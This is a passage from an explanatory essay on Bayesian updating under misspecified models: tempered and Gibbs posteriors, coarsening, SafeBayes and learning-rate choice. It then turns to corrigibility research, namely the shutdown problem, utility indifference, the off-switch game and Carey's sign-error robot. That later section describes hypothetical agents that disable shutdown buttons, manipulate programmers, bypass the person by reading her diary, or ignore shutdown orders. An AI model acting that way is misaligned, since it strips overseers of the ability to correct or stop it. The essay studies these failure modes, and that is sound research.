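The multiplier rule doesn't determine λ. Lanzani's rule calculates it from the data, but someone has to choose c, and no single c is guaranteed to work for every problem. The choice of distance also matters. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also discuss a penalty based on squared differences, which amounts to subtracting a multiple of the variance from expected utility. For the original bet with λ = 10, this penalty gives a value of 6.20 instead of 5.06 and treats the loss as 28% likely instead of 45%.

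The food inspector example shows how hard it can be to choose a good λ. The multiplier rule can in principle protect her from dirty strips before she has thought of them, because her states already include a careful kitchen with five positive tests. But with the same stakes as before, she would leave the restaurant open after five positives only if λ were below about 1.3. With λ that low, she would value the bet with a 90% chance of winning 10 at about −7, and she would refuse almost anything else with a real chance of loss.

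Lowering λ doesn't protect the agent against events that its models rule out. Relative entropy is infinite when p gives positive probability to an event that q rules out, so the agent ignores every such p. Suppose a bet pays 10 if a coin lands heads or tails and loses a million if it lands on its edge. If all the agent's models give the edge a probability of zero, it values the bet at exactly 10, however much it distrusts them. The governor who paid for dead cobras also gave zero probability to what went wrong, so the multiplier rule would have recommended the bounty too.

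Lanzani avoids the problem by assuming that every model gives positive probability to anything that can actually happen. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues trace it to the axiom that an agent is indifferent between two acts if they have the same result with probability one under every structured model. Without that axiom, the penalty for supposedly impossible events can be finite. Someone would still have to decide how large the penalty should be, and the agent would need a state in which the coin lands on its edge.

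## Generalized Bayesian updating, from 2001

The decision rules in the last section make an agent cautious when it chooses, but they don't change how it learns. An agent that suspects all its hypotheses are somewhat wrong could instead give each observation less weight when it updates.

The *tempered posterior* does this with one extra number, the *learning rate* η, which is an exponent on the likelihood:

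P(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ)^η · π(θ)

Here π is the prior, x the data and θ a hypothesis. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need to be scaled to add up to 1. A rate of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. In 2001 the statisticians Stephen Walker and Nils Hjort raised the likelihood to a power to ensure that very flexible models converge on the truth. Similar formulas had appeared in machine learning since about 1990, and Peter Grünwald proposed using the method when the model is wrong in 2011.

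When the agent that allowed a fair coin only two chances of heads, 1/4 and 3/4, saw 54 heads and 46 tails, Bayes' rule gave odds of 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1, in favor of 3/4. With a learning rate of η = 1/2, the odds are 3⁴, or 81 to 1, and with η = 1/10 they are about 2.4 to 1. But a fixed rate only delays such extreme odds. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 80, which gives an agent with a rate of 1/10 odds of 6,561 to 1 again.

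### Bayes' rule as a compromise

The case for changing Bayes' rule in this way starts from another description of the rule itself. Suppose an agent can choose any distribution q over its hypotheses as its new belief, and picks the one that minimizes

E_q[−log p(x | θ)] + D(q ‖ π)

The first term is the average *log-loss*, which is high if q favors hypotheses that made the data improbable. The second is the KL divergence of the new belief from the prior, a penalty for changing one's mind. If we write out both terms and combine the logarithms, the sum becomes

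D(q ‖ Bayesian posterior) − log P(x)

Only the divergence depends on q, and it is zero when q is the Bayesian posterior. So Bayes' rule is the best compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior. (The same algebra gave the multiplier rule its closed form.)

The food inspector starts at 50–50 on whether the kitchen is careless, and one dish tests positive. The sum is 3.11 if she keeps her prior and 2.30 if she becomes certain the kitchen is careless. Its minimum is 2.25, at the Bayesian posterior of about 95%.

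Jewson points out that this justification holds even if every hypothesis is false, as long as one accepts the sum as a good measure of how suitable a belief is. Treating Bayes' rule as a minimization problem also lets one change the quantity being minimized.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, replace the log-loss with any loss l(θ, x) that scores a value θ on the data x. The minimizer is then

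P(θ | x) ∝ exp(−l(θ, x)) · π(θ)

which statisticians call a *Gibbs posterior*. The agent no longer asks which hypothesis generated the data. It wants the value of θ with the smallest expected loss under the true process, whatever that process is. To learn about the median income in a city, for example, it can use the distance |x − θ| between each observed income and a candidate median. A standard Bayesian would first have to model the whole distribution of incomes.

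In one application, Bissiri and colleagues looked for genetic markers linked to survival in 918 patients with colon cancer. They used a loss that depends on how each of 15,608 markers changes a patient's risk relative to other patients, so they didn't need to model how the risk of death develops over time. The method can also use information that has no probability under any hypothesis. If an expert says that θ is close to 0, the agent can treat the remark as a loss of wθ², where w reflects how seriously it takes the expert.

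### What the coherence argument proves

The main condition of Bissiri and colleagues is that an agent should reach the same belief whether it updates on two observations one after the other or on both at once, with their losses added. Putting the loss in an exponential meets this condition because exponentials turn sums of losses into products of weights. Dividing each prior weight by 1 plus the loss would not meet it. A hypothesis with a loss of 1 on each of two observations would keep a quarter of its weight if the agent updated twice, but a third if it updated once.

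The update must also meet four other conditions. Discarding some hypotheses before the update must have the same effect as discarding them after it. A larger loss on some hypotheses must lower their probability. A loss that is the same for every hypothesis must leave the prior unchanged, and adding a constant to any loss must make no difference. Bissiri and colleagues prove that, for three hypotheses, only the exponential form meets all the conditions. They say that the proof extends easily to an infinite list of hypotheses, but that a continuous range needs more work. A second argument starts from the minimization and shows that the penalty for leaving the prior must be the KL divergence. Bissiri and Walker (2012) had reached an earlier form of this result in *Converting information into probability measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence*.

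The argument determines the form of the update rule, but someone still has to choose the loss and its weight, which is the learning rate. An agent that doubles every loss still satisfies all the conditions but learns twice as fast. With log-loss and a model the agent trusts, the natural weight is 1. When the loss is the distance from a median, there is no natural weight, and measuring incomes in cents instead of dollars makes every loss a hundred times as large.

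### Conditioning on being roughly right

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive a rate that falls as data accumulate. They imagine ideal data that really do come from the agent's hypothesis class. What the agent sees is a slightly corrupted copy, perhaps because someone recorded a few results wrongly. It would be a mistake to condition on the ideal data being identical to the observed data. The agent should condition only on their being close:

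P(θ | D(observed frequencies ‖ ideal frequencies) < R)

The agent doesn't know the size R of the corruption, so it gives R an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. After n observations, this *coarsened posterior* is approximately a tempered posterior with

η = 1 / (1 + n/α)

With few observations, η is close to 1 and the agent learns almost as usual, but a large number of observations counts as only about α observations.

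Miller and Dunson test whether a coin is fair, against the alternative that its chance of heads could be anything, with a prior of 50% on each. The experimenters think errors might shift the share of heads by about 0.02. Near 1/2, the divergence is about twice the square of the shift, or 0.0008, so α is 1,250. Suppose the coin is fair, but faulty recording produces 51% heads in 100,000 tosses. By their formulas, standard Bayes then gives the fair coin a probability of about 1 in 1.9 million, while the coarsened posterior gives it 96%. If the share of heads is 56%, well beyond the tolerance, the coarsened posterior gives the fair coin only 0.4%.

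Coarsening also helps the agent that allows only 1/4 and 3/4, because η eventually falls faster than the typical gap between heads and tails grows. With α = 50, typical odds are about 19 to 1 after 100 tosses and 1.5 to 1 after 10,000. The agent ends up near 50–50, as Autzen thought it should when both models are equally false.

A more practical example is sorting data into groups. The data come from two groups with lopsided distributions, but the model describes each group by a symmetric bell curve. The coarsened posterior settles on two groups, while standard Bayes adds more and more bell curves as the sample grows to fit the lopsided shapes, until the two real groups are hard to see.

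The agent may stay less certain than it should, because it treats a million observations as 1,250 even if the data are cleaner than it assumed.

### Losses that resist outliers

Tempering weakens all the evidence equally, which doesn't help much when a few observations do most of the damage, as rare ones can under log-loss. One remedy is a loss with a limit on what a single observation can cost. A common choice is the *β-loss*, which Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, use among others. For one observation x it is

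−p(x | θ)^(β−1) / (β − 1) + (1/β) · Σ p(y | θ)^β

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y (for continuous data it is an integral). As β approaches 1, this becomes the log-loss, apart from a constant. For larger β, the first term can't rise above zero however improbable x was.

Suppose nine measurements are 0 and a tenth is 10, and the agent assumes a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown center. A center of 1 minimizes log-loss, although none of the measurements are 1. Under the β-divergence loss with β = 1.5, the best center is almost exactly 0.

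The β-loss also reverses the earlier ranking of the two weather hypotheses. Under log-loss, the hypothesis that was badly wrong about rain ranked above the one that gave floods a probability of one in a trillion. With β = 2, their expected losses are −0.18 and −0.245 respectively, so the agent now prefers the second hypothesis.

A robust loss changes which errors matter without correcting the model, so whoever picks the loss has to know which errors the agent can tolerate. Jewson notes that many of these losses still lead to the truth when the model class contains it, though they need somewhat more data. If the class is wrong, different losses lead to different members of the class.

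### Points that look easy

In a regression experiment posted in 2014 and published in a shorter version in 2017, Grünwald and van Ommen found that inliers caused problems, as outliers are known to do.

A fair coin toss determined how each data point was generated. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was noise around zero. On tails, both x and y were zero. The best prediction of y was therefore a flat line at zero. The agent considered polynomial curves of every degree up to 50 and wrongly assumed that the noise around the curve had the same variance at every x. Its models still included the flat line, which was also the closest of them to the true distribution in KL divergence.

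With 100 points, about half of them at (0, 0), standard Bayes produced a curve that swung well away from zero. The tempered posterior, with a rate near 0.4, stayed close to the flat line. Standard Bayes also did well when fitted to only the noisy points, so the points that lay exactly on the correct line caused the failure.

In further experiments, the agent could use up to 50 inputs to predict y, only four of which mattered. Standard Bayes moved toward larger and larger models as data came in, and its squared error over the first 100 points was about three times that of the best model. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 available inputs. When the noise really was constant, standard Bayes performed very well in both cases.

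Easy points cause this because the true noise is zero at x = 0 and large elsewhere, which no single curve in the class can match. A mixture can come closer by combining many wiggly, low-noise curves that all pass near (0, 0) and spread out elsewhere. Their average forecast is very narrow at x = 0, which greatly raises the log-likelihood at every easy point. At other values of x, the forecast is worse than the flat line's, but the gain at the easy points outweighs the loss. Bayes' rule favors weights that give the agent's combined forecast a high likelihood, so the weight goes to complex curves whose average is wrong almost everywhere.

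Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, because a better log-likelihood allows a shorter encoding of the data. Under the agent's prior, the chance that its combined forecasts beat the true hypothesis by K or more units of log-likelihood is at most e^(−K). By about the 90th data point, the combined forecasts led the best single model by so much that the agent would have assigned such a lead a probability below e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion.

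Their method, *SafeBayes*, takes away the reward for mixing. For each candidate rate η, it goes through the data in order and adds up

E[−log p(xᵢ | θ)]

with θ drawn from the tempered posterior based on the earlier points. It then picks the rate with the smallest total. Standard Bayes would average the probabilities first and take the logarithm afterward. For the coin agent that gives 1/4 and 3/4 a probability of 50% each, averaging first gives a loss of 0.69 per toss. SafeBayes averages the losses of the two hypotheses and gets 0.84, so their errors can no longer cancel. In the regression problem, a lower rate also strengthens the prior's pull toward small coefficients and so toward flatter curves.

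The example is artificial, and Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often real data behave like this. But the effect persists, on a smaller scale, when the easy points have a little noise instead of being identical.

### Choosing the rate

An agent can't learn the learning rate η just by putting a prior on it. For coin tosses, every likelihood is below 1, and raising it to a smaller power makes it larger, so a rate of zero would always appear to fit best. Grünwald and van Ommen tried choosing the rate whose combined forecasts had the best log-likelihood, but this picked values close to 1 because hypercompression improved the log-likelihood of the forecasts at those rates.

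If the goal is honest error bars, the formulas of Kleijn and van der Vaart give an answer for a single parameter. Tempering changes the posterior variance from 1/(nV) to 1/(ηnV), while the estimate really varies by J/(nV²). The two match when

η = V / J

For the agent that assumed a variance of 1 when the true variance was 4, the right rate is 1/4. With that rate, its 95% intervals again contain the true value about 95% of the time.

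In practice V and J are unknown. One established method fits the posterior to many resampled copies of the data and adjusts the rate until the intervals have the right coverage. Tanaka (2026), in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, needs only two fits, where that method typically took between 1,000 and 10,000 in the same simulations. A first fit shows how sensitive the estimate is to each observation, which indicates how much it would vary from sample to sample. The update is

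new rate = old rate × (posterior variance / estimated sampling variance)

Coverage was close to 95% in most of the simulations but still too low in some small samples. The rate is right for only one quantity at a time, so a model with several parameters may need a separate rate for each.

This method also requires knowing which observations are independent. Suppose infected dishes come in batches of four and the inspector treats them as separate. The right rate is 1/4, but the inspector's calculation will give about 1. Tanaka gives a version for grouped data that handles this, provided someone says which dishes belong together.

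Another proposal, from 2024, was to use the smallest rate at which the fitted model passes the predictive check that Le studied. This can't work for standard regression with bell-curve noise and a conventional vague prior. If the noise variance is known, the p-value is the same at every rate, so either all rates pass or none does. If the variance is unknown, Le's earlier result implies that the choice is fixed in advance, usually at the smallest rate on the list. In Le's simulations, the resulting 90% prediction intervals contained 97–99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as necessary. The result doesn't extend to strongly informative priors or to the complex language model for which the check was first proposed.

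One could also choose the rate that best predicts new data, but Lee and colleagues report a 2025 result by McLatchie and others that predictions hardly depend on the rate in large samples. Suppose a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses and the agent starts with all chances of heads equally likely. Its forecast for heads is 60.0% with η = 1 and 59.8% with η = 1/10, even though the second posterior is about three times as wide. The regression agent had only 100 points for up to 50 coefficients, so it was far from this situation. Lee and colleagues therefore fix the training sample and use separate data to learn about the rate. This gives them a posterior over rates, and also over β if the agent uses the β-loss. They score a rate either by how well it predicts single new observations or by how well the posterior covers the best-fitting parameter, and the two scores can favor different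 rates.

Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated several methods for choosing the learning rate as samples grow from 100 to 5,000, using a regression model that left out a relevant variable. With SafeBayes, the rate settled near a constant. Cross-validation that scores the whole predictive distribution gave rates that shrank roughly like 1/n. Some methods gave an infinite rate, which amounts to ignoring the prior, in a fixed share of cases. Ray and colleagues prove that the posterior mean stays close to the best-fitting value, relative to ordinary sampling error, only if the rate shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. At 1/n, the usual normal approximation to the posterior can fail. Two analysts with the same model and data could therefore end up with very different beliefs because they tuned the rate differently.

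### Where the doubt sits

Bissiri and colleagues insist that their posterior is a genuine state of belief about which θ has the smallest expected loss. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove that generalized updating matches ordinary Bayesian updating only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. One can check this by summing exp(−η · l(θ, x)) over all possible data x, which must give the same total for every θ.

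The distance from a median passes this test, because Bayes' rule would give the same update if errors followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak. Tempering passes when the model is a bell curve with known variance, where a learning rate of 1/4 is equivalent to assuming four times the variance. Tempering fails in most other cases. When an update fails, McAlinn and Takanashi classify the posterior as a decision rule, a way of spreading one's choice over several values of θ with a penalty for departing from a default. On this view, the learning rate is part of the decision maker's preferences.

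Bissiri and colleagues could answer that the rate is a judgment about evidence, since it sets how much information the data carry relative to the prior. That answer is reasonable for the inspector who knows that her dishes come in batches. It is less convincing when an agent chooses the rate to meet a target for coverage or squared error, because two agents could then have different posteriors without disagreeing about anything in the world.

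Replacing likelihoods with loss functions has another drawback. Adding a term to the loss that depends only on the data doesn't affect the posterior, but it changes the normalizing constant that replaces P(x). That constant therefore no longer measures how surprising the data were, which is what Box wanted to use to criticize a model.

An agent comes closest to expressing doubt when it uses coarsening, because it conditions on the claim that its data are imperfect. But it still assumes that behind them lie ideal data generated by a model in its own class. An agent that uses tempering doesn't express any doubt. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero at every positive learning rate, and an agent that assumes it is watching an ordinary coin will forecast about 50% heads for the strictly alternating coin, however slowly it learns. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that lowering the rate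 can't improve the agent's picture of reality, "because we still employ the same model". But it can help the agent find the best member of that model.

The inspector's five positive tests multiply her odds on a careless kitchen by 20⁵ under Bayes' rule and by 20^(5η) under tempering. With her earlier stakes, she closes the restaurant if the odds exceed 2 to 1, so only a rate η below about 0.046 would stop her from closing it. At that rate, five positives on good strips wouldn't persuade her to close it either. If she suspected the strips, she could set the rate that low, but testing them would be better.

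## The off-switch game and misspecified models of people, from 2015

The inspector won't think to test her strips unless she suspects them. But if a colleague who knows about the contaminated batch can tell her to stop, it matters much less that her own hypotheses leave out contamination. Since 2015, AI researchers have been asking what would make a machine accept this kind of correction, and whether doubt about its own goals would be enough.

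### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or turn it off. An agent that maximizes a utility function U has a reason to resist, because U will usually end up higher if the agent keeps running and maximizing it. This is true even if the agent knows that its programmers meant to give it a different function, because U gives no weight to their intentions.

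The *shutdown problem* is a small test case. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation, which may be flawed, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, has no reason to prevent or cause the press, builds only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

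Suppose normal operation is worth 10 units of utility to the agent, and the programmers will press the shutdown button half the time. If shutting down is worth 4, the agent expects 7, so it would give up as much as 3 units to disable the button. If shutting down is worth 16, the agent expects 13, and it could do better by frightening the programmers into pressing the button.

A technique called *utility indifference* adjusts the payoff for shutting down so that the agent expects the same payoff whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that, until it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, such an agent acts as if nobody will. It therefore won't give up any payoff to make sure that the machines it builds will stop on command. It can also raise its expected payoff by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose normal operation is worth 10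 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so the agent expects 5 if it does nothing. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected payoff without a press is 10. The adjustment raises the payoff for shutting down to match, and the agent then expects 10 however the coin lands.

Soares and colleagues also doubted that uncertainty about the utility function would solve the problem. They imagined an agent that aims to maximize people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Its uncertainty doesn't extend to whether satisfaction is the right thing to maximize. They wanted an agent that in some sense understands that it may be flawed, and they thought nobody was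 close to formalizing one.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, were more optimistic about uncertainty. Their robot tries to do what a person wants, is unsure what that is, and treats the person's decision to switch it off as evidence. It is considering an act with utility u for the person. The person knows u, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first, and the payoffs, which the two share, are as follows:

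| Robot's move | If the person would approve | If the person would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | u | u |
| Propose the act and wait | u | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person lets the robot go ahead only if u is positive. Let G be what the robot expects to gain from the cases where u is positive, and L what it expects to lose from those where u is negative, each weighted by its probability. Acting at once is then worth G − L, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth G, because the person blocks every harmful case. So waiting beats the better of the other two moves by

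Δ = min(G, L)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem on free information.

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, illustrates the game with a robot called Robbie that could book an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet. Robbie thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If Robbie asks first, there is a 60% chance that Harriet likes the idea, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The difference of 8 is L, which is the 40% chance that she dislikes the idea multiplied by the average loss of 20 that asking avoids.

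It matters that Harriet's answer depends on what she wants. If she decided by flipping a coin, asking would be worth only 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, and who approves with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−u/β))

where a larger β means more erratic decisions. In the hotel case, asking remains the best move until β reaches about 43. At that point Harriet would turn down the best possible booking about 20% of the time and approve the worst one about 28% of the time. Beyond it, Robbie should book without asking. This is sometimes the right result. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

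Making the robot extremely unsure of everything, so that it always asks, would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what its owner wants and can be more or less uncertain than the signal justifies. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the signal justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

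### Once the robot has learned all it can

Once the robot is certain what the person wants, it has no reason to wait. Suppose Robbie watches Harriet travel for a year and becomes certain that this booking is worth 25 to her. If she never makes a mistake, booking at once and asking first are equally good. If she turns down good hotels by mistake 1% of the time, asking is worth 24.75, so Robbie books without asking. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. An agent that has learned everything it can from people has no further reason to let them decide what it does.

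An agent that anticipates this may stop deferring much earlier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the robot has other sources of information, it may have a reason to disable the switch, consult them, and decide for itself. Suppose Harriet's travel diary would tell Robbie exactly what the booking is worth to her. Disabling the switch and reading the diary is then worth 18. Asking Harriet is also worth 18 if she always answers correctly, but only 16.7 if she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time.

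Giving the agent doubts that it can never resolve doesn't help. If Robbie thinks Harriet's behavior reveals nothing about what she wants, it has no reason to listen to her either. An agent that can't learn more about its utility function behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of the possible functions.

Russell, a designer of the off-switch game, agrees that Robbie will eventually stop deferring but thinks this can be harmless. Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 12 cents and a staple at 88 cents. If Robbie's initial beliefs give those values a positive probability, it will eventually become certain of them. It will then do whatever she would have done in its place, so she will never want to switch it off. This seems right about preferences, but Robbie must also know the relevant facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knows perfectly what a person wants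 can still choose something disastrous if it lacks a fact that the person has.

It is less harmless if Robbie has ruled out Harriet's actual preferences from the start. In Russell's example, Robbie is certain that she values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents, when the true figure is 12. Robbie then becomes certain that the figure is 25 cents, as Berk's result predicts, because 25 is the nearest value it considers possible. From then on, Robbie doesn't ask for permission, even though that figure is wrong. The same can happen with a wider range if Harriet values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents on weekends, because no single number describes her preferences. Russell also imagines a robot that has a long list of people's concerns about the climate, such as sea level and rainfall, but nobody thought to include the color of the sky. If turning the sky orange would slightly improve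 the items on the list, the robot would do it.

Both sides therefore expect the robot to stop deferring, but they disagree about whether it will be right about people's preferences by then. That depends on whether the problem is realizable, meaning that people's actual preferences are in the robot's hypothesis class. The critics reply that nobody knows how to write down such a class, and that people who did would have little need for an off switch. They add that a robot with the wrong class would resist attempts to replace that class, for the same reason that an agent with a fixed utility function resists changes to that function.

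Russell's remedy is to allow for an unlimited number of attributes that Robbie doesn't know about yet. When the attributes it knows can't explain Harriet's decisions, Robbie can infer that something else matters to her and try to work out what it is. Russell's group had done something similar for unknown objects with BLOG, but in 2019 he knew of no working robot of this kind. Robbie also can't easily tell when to make this inference, because a decision that makes no sense to it could mean either that its model of Harriet is missing something or that she made a mistake.

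### Orders that no hypothesis can explain

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a robot that faces this ambiguity. In each round a person orders one of 10 actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Every action has 10 features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

reward(a) = θ₁ · φ₁(a) + … + θ₁₀ · φ₁₀(a)

The features φ of each action are known to both. Only the person knows the weights θ, which measure how much each feature matters to her, so the robot has to infer them from her orders. The simulation draws the weights and features at random from a standard bell curve. The person is *noisily rational*, which means that she orders action a with a probability proportional to

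e^(reward(a)/β)

With β = 2, as in most of the simulations, she is about 2.7 times as likely to order one action as another whose reward is 2 lower.

Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot's model is correct and it acts on its average posterior estimate of the weights, it does at least as well in expectation as a robot that always obeys. It does strictly better over time unless the person is perfectly rational. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best. If the person is more erratic, the robot has more to gain in the long run, but it learns from her more slowly.

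They recommend a simpler robot that ignores its prior and uses the weights that make the orders so far most probable. This *maximum-likelihood* robot obeys the first order it receives if some set of weights would make that order the best choice and the allowed weights can be large enough. Misjudging how erratic the person is doesn't affect the robot's choices, because halving the assumed β, for example, halves all the estimated weights and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

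Neither robot ever carries out an order that no set of weights would make optimal. Suppose a robot's model of routes includes only their speed. The robot takes the fastest route if it infers that the person likes speed, and the slowest if it infers that she dislikes it. If she orders a middling route because of the view, the robot won't take it, however often she repeats the order. It concludes only that she doesn't care much about speed. In an example from Milli and colleagues, three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the middle one can never be the single best. If the middle action is to switch off, the robot will never obey an order to switch off.

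Such orders become common when the robot's model leaves out features that matter. If the model has only one feature, just two of ten actions can be optimal, the one with the most of it and the one with the least, whereas with ten random features any of the ten can be. In the simulations, robots with missing features were less obedient than robots with the correct model, and they sometimes did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots with superfluous features were more obedient than those with the correct model, and they still learned the true weights because their hypotheses included a weight of zero on every irrelevant feature. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. This is good advice, but designers can't include features they haven't thought of.

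Milli and colleagues also have the robot test whether its model is missing features. The robot obeys every order for the first ten rounds. Then, for each of those orders, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the action it was told to take. With a good model, the two actions should nearly always match. If the share of matches falls below a chosen threshold, the robot obeys all orders from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

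This is a model check of the kind that Box and Gelman recommend, with the advantage that the robot doesn't need a better hypothesis when its model fails, because it can fall back on the person's orders. But the test checks each order separately, so it can miss errors that appear only when orders are compared. If Robbie allows every possible value for a paperclip, any single choice Harriet makes fits one of them. Robbie would pass the test and then settle on one value for both weekdays and weekends.

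### A robot with a sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what these robots do if their programmers have made a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot infers a person's goals from her behavior.) In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth

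2 − 52θ

where θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The robot then believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. With a probability of 5%, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which costs 50. This contributes −2.5 to the expected payoff. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever she does.

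An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, but shutting down is a mistake under both of its hypotheses. It assumes that people give a random order less than 1% of the time, and it takes the order to shut down for one of these. Because a random order to shut down is equally likely under either hypothesis, the order doesn't change the robot's beliefs.

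A prior that is too narrow has the same effect as a sign error, and may be a more likely mistake. If Robbie is certain that the hotel is worth between 5 and 60 to Harriet, booking and asking both have an expected value of 32.5. Robbie may be very unsure of the exact value and see no benefit in asking, even if Harriet would hate the hotel.

Carey next considers a robot with a hard-wired response to the shutdown order. The person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a path on which the button doesn't work, it takes that path, and the person again loses on average. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct robot shut itself down at once, which makes it useless. A simple version of utility indifference works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly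 worse off, but fails if the robot gains a little by avoiding it, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else.

The test that Milli and colleagues propose can fail too. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and represents both as "action A". A person always orders the good one. The robot sees her order action A every time, so its model predicts her perfectly and passes the test. The robot then chooses action A on its own, but does the bad action each time. If the good action was to shut down, the robot has learned to permanently ignore orders to shut down.

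Carey doesn't dispute the theorems, which assume that the robot has the correct prior and the correct form for the reward function. But people want an off switch for when something has gone wrong, and the prior may be one of the things that is wrong. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for people to verify. The robot would also need an incentive to keep the module intact even when much of its model is wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

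### When the robot knows more than the person

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets the person and the assistant each see only part of the situation. Both are rational and want the same thing, and the assistant's model is correct.

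In one of their examples, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant has a piece of code and knows whether it is of the legacy type, written for version 1.0, or the modern type, written for version 2.0, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the following payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

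| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to approve when she has version 2.0 and refuse otherwise, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, which can't do much harm, and asks only about modern code. This plan is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75, and no other plan is as good. The best possible assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational.

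Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without any loss, as in the original game. If the assistant knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the woman can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks her before running code. If she can see the full number, it does best to run one type of code without asking. She can then make finer decisions about the other type, and these work best when she can infer the type from being asked.

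The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell her what it knows. If it can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer, and in the original example the payoff rises to 2. But partial communication can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which an assistant that always defers hardly ever does so once it is allowed one more possible message.

They note that avoiding shutdown is optimal here only according to the game's payoffs, which may not capture everything the person cares about. An assistant with the wrong payoffs would follow the same reasoning. Suppose that legacy code seriously damages version 2.0, for a payoff of −10 instead of −1, and the woman knows this but the assistant doesn't. Its plan is now worth −0.5 on average, while always asking would be worth 0, because she would refuse every time. The assistant won't learn that she objects,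 because legacy code is the one thing it doesn't ask her about.

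## Pessimistic learners and infra-Bayesianism, from 2019

An assistant with the wrong payoffs may never ask about the one action its user would object to. It might ask more often if it planned for the worst of several hypotheses instead of their average. Since 2019, researchers have designed agents that plan this way or ask for help while still learning, when a single mistake can be permanent.

### Traps

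Theorists usually judge an agent that learns from rewards by its *regret*, the difference between the total reward the best policy for its environment would get and the total the agent gets. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round goes to zero. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example where no agent can guarantee this. In one environment, action a gives a reward of 1 every time, but taking action b even once leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, a and b are swapped. The agent has to act before it has any evidence about which environment it is in, and whichever action it takes first leads to the zero-reward state in one of them.

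Kosoy calls such a state a *trap*. Most guarantees for learning agents require either that there are no traps or that the agent can start again after each attempt. Neither condition is realistic for an agent that performs surgery or controls a spaceship.

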